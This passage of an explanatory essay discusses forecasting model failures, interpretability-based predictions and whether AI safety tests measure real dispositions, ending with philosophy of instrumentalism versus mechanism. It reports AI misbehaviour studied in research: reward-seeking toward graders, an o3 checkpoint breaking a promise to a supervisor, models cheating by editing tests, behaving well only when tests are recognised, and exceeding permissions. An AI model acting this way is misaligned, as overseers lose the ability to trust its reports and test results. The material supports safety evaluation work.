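The line also helps little when models have nearly the same in-distribution accuracy. The 100 copies of BERT, for example, were nearly tied on MNLI but differed widely on HANS. Developers can use in-distribution accuracy to tell a weak model from a strong one, but they often have to choose between strong ones.

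### When better models do worse

A strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can hide a large group of examples on which the correlation is negative. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models for each of several tasks and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each model got right. They then used an optimizer to search for examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. In one task, the models decided whether a chest X-ray showed anything abnormal. The correlation was 0.86 across all 71,433 X-rays from a new source, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them.

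A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose two models are tested on 100 X-rays, 75 of which form a subset. The model with higher in-distribution accuracy gets 52 of the 75 right and 23 of the other 25. The model with lower in-distribution accuracy gets 54 and 13. The first model gets more right overall, 75 to 67, although it does worse on three quarters of the X-rays.

About half of the comments in a toxicity detection test formed such a subset, but only 6% of the sketches in an object recognition test did. Because the optimizer was searching for this pattern, the researchers checked the subsets on models the search had not used. They also found strong positive correlations in random subsets and weak ones among the examples that models most often got wrong, so the search had not just picked the hardest cases. Incorrect labels could still explain part of the pattern, since a better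 model is more likely to disagree with them. The search also needs the right answers for the new data, so it can't forecast failures, only locate them afterward.

Under some conditions, the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy reverses for a whole test set. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments with handwritten digits whose color was a weak clue to the label. The researchers made some of the training labels wrong, then tested the models on digits for which color was less informative. When few labels were wrong, models that did better in-distribution also did better on this test, but when many were wrong, the models that did better in-distribution did worse on it. In a similar experiment with satellite images, the reversal disappeared when the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted all the wrong labels.

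Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks show a straight-line relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy because they don't include the changes in misleading cues that would hurt a model. If so, the line partly reflects which changes researchers chose to test, and in-distribution accuracy may be a poor guide to how a model will perform when a change of inputs breaks a shortcut.

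### Checking for the usual mechanism

Huang and colleagues used a model's internal mechanism to forecast its errors. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, on five tasks:

- choosing the right name, as in the sentence about Mary and John
- checking whether a price is within a range
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects
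- pretending not to know Harry Potter when asked which book a passage comes from

They changed each task in two ways that left the correct method the same, such as adding typos or using another currency sign. Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, assumes that the model is more likely to be right if it handles a new question in the same way as earlier questions that it answered correctly. It has four steps:

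1. Start with an account of how the model does the task. Use DAS on ordinary questions that the model answered correctly to find the directions that hold the account's key value.
2. Run the model on a new question and record that value.
3. Copy the value into runs on several of the ordinary questions.
4. Count how often the output is the one the account predicts. The higher the share, the more likely it is that the model answered the new question correctly.

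In the task with names, the key value is whether the right name came first or second. Suppose a new question contains two poets' names written in Chinese, and the model picks the second. The researchers don't need to know whether that answer is right. They copy the model's position value from the new question into an ordinary question about Mary and John. If the model then picks whichever name came second, and does the same in other ordinary questions, it probably found the position in the usual way. If not, it may have answered the new question by some other route, so its answer gets a low score.

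Counterfactual simulation gave the best forecasts for eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUROC for distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones by 13.84% over earlier methods. On ordinary price questions, a probe trained to recognize correct answers from activations at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. With a different currency sign, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856, so choosing the method with the better in-distribution result would have meant choosing the one that did worse after the change.

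In the city task, the researchers gave the model two worked examples from the same country, then asked about a city in another. They compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence, which is based on the probability the model assigns to its own answer.

| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
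| Italy | 87% | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

Confidence was as good a guide as counterfactual simulation when the change did little harm, but much worse when the model made more errors.

On MMLU, knowing the mechanism helped little. On the ordinary questions, counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.785, compared with 0.810 for confidence. When the researchers added a fifth option claiming that the correct answer was A, simulation had 0.810 and confidence 0.770. MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the only available account of the mechanism described how the model selects an option, not how it works out which one is right.

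A value can also strongly affect the answer and still be a poor basis for a forecast. Directions with a higher IIA generally gave better forecasts, but some in the early layers had a high IIA and gave poor ones. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these early values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. If the mistake happens in a later layer, the early value will not reflect it.

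The researchers tested every method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Errors are usually rarer than that, so more of the warnings would be false in practice. With the other currency sign, the model got 9% of the price questions wrong. A method that caught 80% of those errors and wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers would flag about 25 of every 100 answers, and only seven of those would be errors. Counterfactual simulation also requires running the model on each new question, so developers can use it to warn a user about a doubtful answer but not to predict which future questions the model will get wrong.

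### Counting or nesting parentheses

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) based their forecasts on ordinary inputs alone. They trained 270 small networks to label strings of parentheses as true or false. A network could get every training example right by checking either that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or that the parentheses were properly nested. A properly nested string also has equal numbers, but its closing parentheses never outnumber its opening ones at any point when read from the left.

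| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Yes | Training, labeled true |
| `(()(` | No | No | Training, labeled false |
| `())(` | Yes | No | Later test only |

All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the first two kinds. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings of the third kind. All of these are true under the counting rule, and 66 networks labeled them true. All are false under the nesting rule, and 28 networks labeled at least 90% of them false.

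Another 18 networks used a rule the researchers had not expected, labeling a string true if it began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have been using this rule on the ordinary strings, because it would have mislabeled about half of the false ones. So even a correct account of how these networks handled ordinary strings could have led to a wrong forecast.

To forecast which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads as it processed ordinary strings. They called a position a violation if the closing parentheses up to that point outnumbered the opening ones, as at the third symbol of `())(`. They called a head hierarchical if the amount of attention clearly separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went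 on to label most of the test strings false. About a third of the networks that labeled most of the test strings false had no hierarchical head.

On networks held back for testing, the presence of a hierarchical head predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.85, while a formula that used only the number of layers and heads and the strength of weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) reached 0.95. But for combinations of layers and weight decay that were missing from the data used to fit the formula, its AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.73 for hierarchical heads. Looking inside the networks was therefore most useful when there were no earlier results from networks trained in the same way.

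The researchers then tested whether these heads helped carry out the nesting rule by making every head in a network spread its attention equally over all earlier symbols. After this change, networks with heads that always favored violations labeled fewer test strings false, so those heads had supported the nesting rule. A second type of head, more common on ordinary strings, favored violations only if the last symbol was itself a violation, and otherwise favored the other positions. Networks with this type labeled more test strings false after the change, so its attention pattern had been working against the nesting rule even though its presence predicted that rule.

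This reversal appeared when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behavior on the test strings. When they instead used behavior on ordinary strings, as they had for the forecasts, the intervention tended to weaken nesting for both types. A quarter of the heads classified as the second type on ordinary strings consistently favored violations on the test strings.

These effects would have been hard to predict from the same intervention on ordinary strings, where it lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Its effects on ordinary and test strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may have backup mechanisms that work on ordinary strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

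They also studied 79 larger networks that turn statements into questions, where a grammatical rule competes with one based on word order. Some networks had an attention head that focused on the verb the grammatical rule would move, and 76% of these mostly followed that rule on new sentences. But the published figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 networks did too, so finding the head only modestly helps predict which networks will follow the rule. Disabling the head changed the average result by less than one percentage point, so in this case it had little effect on whether networks followed the rule.

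### Why the two studies don't conflict

Huang and colleagues concluded that only features a model uses can reliably signal its errors, but Li and colleagues made useful forecasts from heads that could be irrelevant to a rule or even oppose it. They were forecasting different things. Huang and colleagues were predicting which of one model's answers would be wrong, so they needed a signal that changed with the model's computation on each question. Li and colleagues were sorting many networks by the rule each had learned. A side effect of learning the rule is enough for that, just as a doctor can recognize measles by a rash that doesn't cause the disease.

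But a side effect may accompany the rule only in networks with similar training, and the heads forecast less accurately for unfamiliar training settings. Li and colleagues could check the connection because they had hundreds of comparable networks and knew how each behaved on the test strings. A company with a single large model usually has no such set of networks to check against.

With a single model, researchers can instead try to design an input that should make it fail. Lee and colleagues propose doing this before release, by studying the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to work out which other inputs might cause problems. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 example in which Gurnee and colleagues inspected a model's attention patterns during a counting task and used them to construct a "visual illusion" that exposed a specific weakness.

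### Forecasting failures on olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tests whether researchers can make such forecasts for models that solve difficult mathematics problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it correctly and a type of change, such as rewording. They must predict whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions. Their programs can use the model's weights, activations and output probabilities, and the organizers rank entries by the share of correct predictions.

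The organizers chose 180 problems from recent olympiad-level contests and kept 30 of them secret for the final test. To produce altered versions, mathematicians write each solution as a short program. For example, one problem gives the side lengths of a triangle and asks for another length as a fraction, and its program can calculate the answer for other suitable side lengths. Other alterations rename things, move the problem to a different setting, add irrelevant details or typos, or remove information so that the problem has no solution.

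Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe was correct up to 58% of the time, and a classifier based on signs of uncertainty in the model's reasoning reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. With margins of 7.5 and 10 percentage points, the probe's advantage over guessing is small and uncertain. Counterfactual simulation would be hard to apply because it requires an account of how the model solves each problem.

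An entry could also score well for the wrong reason. If some models cope with changes much better than others, a program might predict failures just by recognizing which model it was given, much as the pneumonia network could use which hospital an X-ray came from. The organizers plan to report accuracy separately for each model, which would help expose this.

They also published examples in which a change caused a large drop in accuracy:

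| Model | Change to the problem | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rewording | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typos | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Expert edits that keep the answer | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Different setting | 60% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | No solution | 100% | 10% |

In the last example, the model had to recognize that the altered problem had no solution. These are selected cases, so they don't show how much accuracy falls on average. Each row covers a single problem, and every percentage is a multiple of ten, which may mean the organizers made only ten attempts at each version. If so, the drop from 60% to 30% could easily be due to chance. Newer models may also do better on the altered problems.

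The organizers planned to publish the final leaderboard on December 1, 2026, but as of December 5 they do not appear to have announced any results. The Fields Model Initiative's website for the competition, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists a workshop for December 11.

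## Do safety tests measure the disposition they are named for?

Safety tests are harder to interpret than forecasts about olympiad problems, which are easy to check because the altered problem has a known answer. A developer who sees a model behave honestly in a test wants to know whether it has a disposition to be honest, meaning that it would also be honest in other circumstances. A test named for honesty has construct validity only if that disposition produces the good results, but other mechanisms could produce them too.

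### Three accounts of good behavior

A model that is always honest in tests may hold the values its developers intended, or it may behave well only when it recognizes a test. It may also be *reward-seeking*, which means it does whatever it believes its *grader* rewards. A grader is the process that scores a model's outputs, in training or afterward.

| Situation | Intended values | Reward-seeking | Good behavior only in recognized tests |
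|---|---|---|---|
| A recognized test; the model believes the grader rewards honesty | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| A recognized test; the model believes the grader rewards finishing the task by any means | Honest | Dishonest if that helps | Honest |
| Real use; the model believes a monitor rewards honesty | Honest | Honest | May be dishonest |
| Real use; the model knows of no grader | Honest | Unclear | May be dishonest |

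Honest answers can't distinguish the three accounts if the model recognizes the test and expects honesty to score well. More than one account can also apply to the same model, which may try to satisfy users in ordinary chat but think about graders when it writes code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs.

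### The agent that ran past the coin

An early example of good behavior with the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned the game by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behavior that earns reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar experiment with 100,000 computer-generated levels and 200 million time steps.

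The trained agent was good at reaching the coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level. Its behavior was therefore consistent with either looking for the coin or heading for the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it often missed the coin and went to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system's skills carry over to new inputs but the intended goal does not. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin.

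Even an agent that ignores coins will run into some, so collecting a few doesn't show that an agent is pursuing them. *CoinRun* points out that a trained agent may collect slightly more simply because it has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

The more often the coin appeared in random places during training, the less often the agent ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins evenly over the last 20% of the level was enough to make agents go for coins anywhere. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied over 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as a driver of the agents' behavior there, much as image classifiers favor cues that are easy to extract.

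### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Moving the coin worked because afterward only one of the two goals earned the reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that this remedy may fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will earn full reward on the new training examples too.

They therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

1. They described a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
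2. A language model turned the description into about 4,600 documents for each authority, including news articles and internal memos. These covered what the authorities wanted but not how AI models behave, so that a model could not simply imitate them.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared the results.

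An earlier version with only one authority failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Setting two authorities against each other removes this ambiguity. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognize that as a test. In one selected transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

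The researchers measured the difference between the two copies in log odds:

Δ = ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ is how often the model does something when it believes the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and *p*₂ is how often it does so with the preferences swapped. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader.

In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The researchers tested two checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

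| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise: preferences swapped | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern, and one that was honest whenever it recognized a test would have kept its promise in both cases. The late checkpoint's results fit reward-seeking much better than either of these. Before it learned anything from the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion, so that belief changed little. Most of the difference between the two copies came from the one that learned that the grader rewards honesty.

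A second set of experiments tested the model at four stages of the same training run on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little when other authorities, such as users and EU law, conflicted, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority the documents described.

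To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method correctly identified the grader and leadership versions on all four sets of tasks. For the version trained to please users, it incorrectly showed a slight lean toward the grader on three of the four. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of style, the average shift toward the grader was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

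The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their procedure many times to get reliable results, and warn that a negative result on a new model could be due to a poor setup.

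### Which traits spread in training

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that the grader does not score. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in half of its attempts at a task, and 80% of those attempts succeed, compared with 40% of the others. If training copied attempts in proportion to their success, the share in which the model thinks about its grader would rise from 50% to 67%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a change in a trait to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. In a simulation with a fixed reward rule, traits became more common if they happened to accompany high reward and rarer if they accompanied low reward.

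Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when those pressures favor reward-seeking, and proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even when it is rare at the start.

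This is consistent with CoinRun, where more variety led the agent to pursue the intended goal. Running to the right fails once the coin moves, but satisfying the grader earns reward in every environment, and so does doing what the developers intend if the graders reward it. Variety can therefore eliminate narrow rules without favoring either of these general ones. If some graders reward the wrong thing, reward-seeking has the advantage.

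For behavior that a grader can detect, such forecasts already have some success. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measured how much reward each kind of misbehavior earned compared with the alternatives before reinforcement learning began. From this, it predicted whether the misbehavior would spread or shrink under different reward rules. A related equation forecast the gains in individual parts of the reward:

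d*R*/d*t* = *c*σ

Here *R* is the average reward, σ is the spread of rewards among a model's attempts at the same problem, and *c* is a constant. When *c* was estimated from a single run, predicted and actual gains correlated at 0.79 across 318 runs. This approach would be harder to apply to reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking answer can be identical to an honest one.

### Did the model behave well because it noticed the test?

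Researchers measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, usually with another language model as the judge. They also train probes to detect it in the model's activations.

Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the technical report published with the model, that the model often recognized tests, according to *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, October 2025). In 2026, Apollo Research found this evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast.

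A model that stops mentioning tests may still recognize them, because written mentions and internal signals of test awareness can change differently during training. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* tracked the written mentions. They were almost absent at first (about 1%), rose sharply when the model trained on example answers, collapsed when it trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal signal in Olmo checkpoints. The signal was present before any of these training stages, grew during training on example answers and then stayed stable.

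Nor does a mention prove that recognizing the test changed the model's behavior. An obviously artificial scenario might make a model both more likely to mention a test and more likely to be careful. In this invented example, mentioning a test makes no difference within either kind of scenario:

| Scenarios | Good behavior when the model mentions a test | Good behavior when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
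| 100 obvious ones | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| 100 subtle ones | 12 of 20 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| All 200 | 84 of 100 (84%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |

Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that recognizing a test improved behavior by 18 percentage points. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it did. Højmark and colleagues note that reasoning about graders often doesn't correspond clearly to what a model then does. A model can also react to a grader without mentioning it. They cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

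Researchers can test whether recognition affects behavior by *steering* the model, which means adding or subtracting a direction found by a probe as the model runs. Heidari and colleagues found that steering could change how often models mentioned being in a test. These effects grew with each stage of training, even though the internal signal stayed stable after training on example answers. A probe's reading therefore doesn't show how strongly the signal influences the output.

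Anthropic found a larger effect when it steered Claude Fable 5 away from its representation of the grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, this changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. That is stronger evidence that the representation affects behavior than a remark in the model's reasoning. But steering can also disrupt other processes, so comparing the result with steering in random directions of the same size would help show whether the grader representation was responsible. A model that mentions tests less often after steering is not necessarily less safe, so researchers also have to measure its actions.

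### How much good behavior shifts the odds

Good behavior in many varied settings is still evidence about a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is strong evidence that behavior on such tasks changed, but weaker evidence about why, since all three accounts can predict a perfect score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

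Good results are weaker evidence of the intended values when models recognize more of the tests. Suppose a model with the intended values behaves well 99% of the time, while a second model behaves well 99% of the time in tests it recognizes and 80% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that the tests are independent. If the models recognize none of them, 20 good results favor the intended values by (0.99/0.80)²⁰, or about 71 to 1. If the models recognize 90% of them, the second model behaves well 97.1% of the time, and 20 good results favor the intended values by only about 1.5 to 1. Reaching 71 to 1 would then take about 220 good results.

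Running more tests may not help distinguish reward-seeking from the intended values. If the model correctly believes that every grader rewards good behavior, good results would leave the odds between the two unchanged, no matter how many tests there are or how varied their subjects. Tests in which the model believes the grader rewards something else can shift those odds, as the promise-keeping experiment did for the late o3 checkpoint.

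These calculations compare only the accounts on the list. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself but carry different risks. A model might please its grader to get reward as an end in itself, or to avoid retraining that would change its other goals. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, so their experiment can't distinguish them.

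## When is accurate prediction enough?

If two accounts of an AI model predict the same behavior in every test, some philosophers would see no need to choose between them. *Instrumentalism* is the view that a theory is a tool for predicting observations and doesn't have to be true of what produces them. *Scientific realism* is the view that science aims at theories that are also true of what produces the observations. An instrumentalist would ask only for predictive adequacy from an observer's model of an AI system, while a realist would also want mechanistic correctness.

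### The case for prediction

The French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) held a view close to instrumentalism. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argues that the sole purpose of a physical theory is to represent and classify experimental laws, and that scientists can judge it only by comparing its consequences with those laws. He also doubted that an experiment could establish one mechanism by ruling out another. Léon Foucault had found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, the opposite of what Newton's particle theory predicted, and concluded that light was a wave. Duhem replied that light might be neither particles nor a wave. Still, he expected physics to approach a "natural classification" that would reflect the real nature of things, and some scholars therefore deny that he was an instrumentalist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*.

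Bas van Fraassen proposed a related view, *constructive empiricism*, in 1980. He takes a theory's claims about electrons literally, as true or false, but thinks scientists can accept the theory without believing those claims. They need to believe only that it is *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008) explains, both beliefs go beyond the evidence, but belief in the theory's truth goes further. Realists object that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were false. Van Fraassen answers that theories compete and only the successful ones survive, so their success is no surprise. People likewise drop an account of an AI system when its predictions fail, so an account that has lasted for years may fit only the inputs people have tried.

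The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the use of prediction in studying minds. His *intentional stance*, which goes back to *Intentional Systems* (1971), means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. People do this with a chess program when they assume it wants to win.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates the advantage of predicting a system without simulating its mechanism. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbors are on. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer could predict the computer's next move by calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out its best move. The second method is much quicker but sometimes wrong, since the program may play badly or stray cells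 may damage the machine.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every detail, whatever process produced the data. He shows two sets of pictures with the same five black bars. For the first set, a program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, with random errors added. For the second, it scattered dots around five centers and sharpened the result by repeatedly giving small groups of dots the color of the majority. Dennett argues that it can be rational to call the pictures in both sets "bars", even with good evidence of which process made which. But he notes that the first process almost always puts the edges of the bars in exactly the same places, while the second is more likely to put them slightly to one side. An observer who had to predict the exact edges would do better knowing which process made the picture.

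In Dennett's view, how much error to accept depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort the observer can put in. He imagines two people who bet on a woman's behavior using different accounts of her beliefs. Both do well in the long run, but they disagree about whether she will take her own life. Dennett argues that the outcome need not show whose account was better, because the loser can dismiss this miss as noise, just as the winner dismissed earlier misses about what she would order for dinner. That is reasonable if only the total winnings matter, but to someone responsible for her safety, a wrong prediction about suicide matters far more than one about dinner.

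Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist. In their study of parentheses, attention heads that could work against the nesting rule still helped predict which networks would follow it, and the researchers consider such predictions valuable whether or not the heads cause the behavior. They point out that geneticists also learn from correlations, such as one between red hair and tolerance to painkillers, and that interventions can mislead. For example, editing genes with CRISPR can activate a protein that suppresses tumors, and researchers may then unknowingly select cells in which that protein's response is defective, which distorts studies of cancer. Li and colleagues are not strict instrumentalists, however, because they use the heads to infer which algorithm the network follows, though they don't claim that a particular head carries out the rule.

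### The case for mechanism

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still won't prevent the storm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this example to argue that explanation depends more on causes than on prediction.

Woodward (2000) defines an intervention on a variable *X* as an outside process that changes *X* in such a way that any change in another variable *Y* is entirely due to the change in *X*. In this account, an explanation shows how *Y* would respond to such interventions. The relationship between *X* and *Y* doesn't have to hold under every possible change, but the more changes it holds under, the more *invariant* it is.

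In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver distinguishes models that explain from those that are only *phenomenally adequate*, meaning their inputs and outputs match the real system's closely enough for the purpose. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve cell. The equations could also predict many electrical features of other nerve cells, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the pulse. Their equations relied on imaginary "activation particles" in the cell's membrane. Later researchers found the proteins responsible, which form channels that let sodium and potassium through. This discovery explains why tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks the sodium channels, stops the pulse. Craver points out that two proposed mechanisms can account equally well for normal pulses and still differ considerably under unusual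 conditions.

Craver calls this defense of mechanism "instrumentalist" because it rests on how useful explanations are for controlling a system. As indirect evidence, Craver cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees, who had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube without dropping it into a trap. Only three of seven learned to do this, apparently by following a rule of inserting the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless, they kept following the rule. This suggests that they didn't understand the trap, though the rule still got them the peanut. If Povinelli had changed the tube in a different way, following the rule could have lost them the peanut.

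Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that an explanation doesn't have to identify a system's parts. He contends that some models of object recognition and categorization meet the standards for a good explanation without describing a mechanism in Craver's sense.

### Which inputs must the predictions cover?

The two sides are closer than they appear, because van Fraassen's standard is much stricter than a good test score. A theory is empirically adequate only if it fits all observable events, past and future, including those nobody has observed. The claim "This classifier recognizes horses by their shape" predicted the Fisher vector classifier's answers well on the usual photographs, but it failed when researchers pasted a source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari. The claim was never empirically adequate, even before that test, because it had to fit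 the test's result too.

Critics ask why van Fraassen wants theories to fit more than what people have already observed, since the evidence so far can't show that a theory will fit anything else. He and Bradley Monton reply that if scientists aimed only to fit past observations, they would have no scientific reason to run an experiment that produced something new. A follower of van Fraassen therefore has as much reason as Craver to test an AI system on unfamiliar inputs.

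They still disagree about inputs that will never occur. Woodward and Craver want an explanation to cover interventions that nobody will ever make, while empirical adequacy concerns only what actually happens. Developers seldom know which inputs they can safely ignore, so this disagreement has little effect on how they should test most systems. It matters more when the possible inputs are few and known. The networks that add modulo 59 have only 3,481 possible inputs, so someone who has checked every answer can rely on them without knowing the method. They would need to know more to shrink a network by removing parts, because removing the same number of circles lowered the accuracy of one network but not the other.

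Many disputes about whether a prediction is good enough are therefore about the range of cases it covers. The description "This network is highly accurate at detecting pneumonia" may be good enough for someone who will use the network on the same mix of patients from the same two hospitals, but it could mislead someone who plans to use it in Indiana.

### Is there such a thing as a wrong mechanism?

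Williams and colleagues deny that any one level of description is the true one, so a critic might say that a "wrong" mechanism is only one described at an unpopular level. Their example is sparse autoencoders, which divide a model's activity into more or fewer features depending on the researcher's choices. One might produce a single feature for dogs, for instance, and another a feature for each breed. They see no need to assume only one division is correct. Woodward's approach may not settle which level to use either. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, notes that this approach lets high-level descriptions count as explanations, but that its early versions apparently gave no reason to think them better than detailed physical ones.

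As the critic says, nobody can judge an account until its level is clear, but an account can still fail at its own level. One proposal is that Alpaca checks whether a price is in a range by finding the range's midpoint, and another is that it checks each bound separately. The midpoint proposal predicted the effects of swaps less accurately. Both proposals describe the algorithm, so a difference in level doesn't explain the gap in accuracy.

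Another objection is that whether a cue is a shortcut depends on what people want the system to do. Pneumonia was more common on Mount Sinai's wards than in its emergency department, so an administrator estimating next week's cases has good reason to use a patient's department. For a doctor who wants a second opinion on an X-ray, the department is a shortcut. The doctor already knows it and may count the same evidence twice if the network's answer depends on it. But what people want from the network doesn't change whether it uses the department, and anyone who believes that it examines only the lungs is wrong about its mechanism in both cases.

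A third objection is that a large enough collection of rough rules may work as well as the mechanism people imagine. Dennett points out that many small processes can produce an orderly pattern that none of them follows, and that birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Lange and Kording argue that people manage in a complicated world with causal models that are incomplete but good enough to act on, and that machine learning should aim for similarly useful models. Language models that do arithmetic with many small rules could be reliable in this sense.

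This is a good reply to the claim that any system that uses heuristics will fail. But accuracy on ordinary inputs can't show whether the collection of heuristics is robust. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks that judged unfamiliar strings by their first parenthesis were using a rule left over from early training, which the networks had learned to suppress only on ordinary strings. Even if the rules are reliable, an observer who thinks the system carries digits is still mistaken, though the mistake may never have consequences.

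### What is a check worth?

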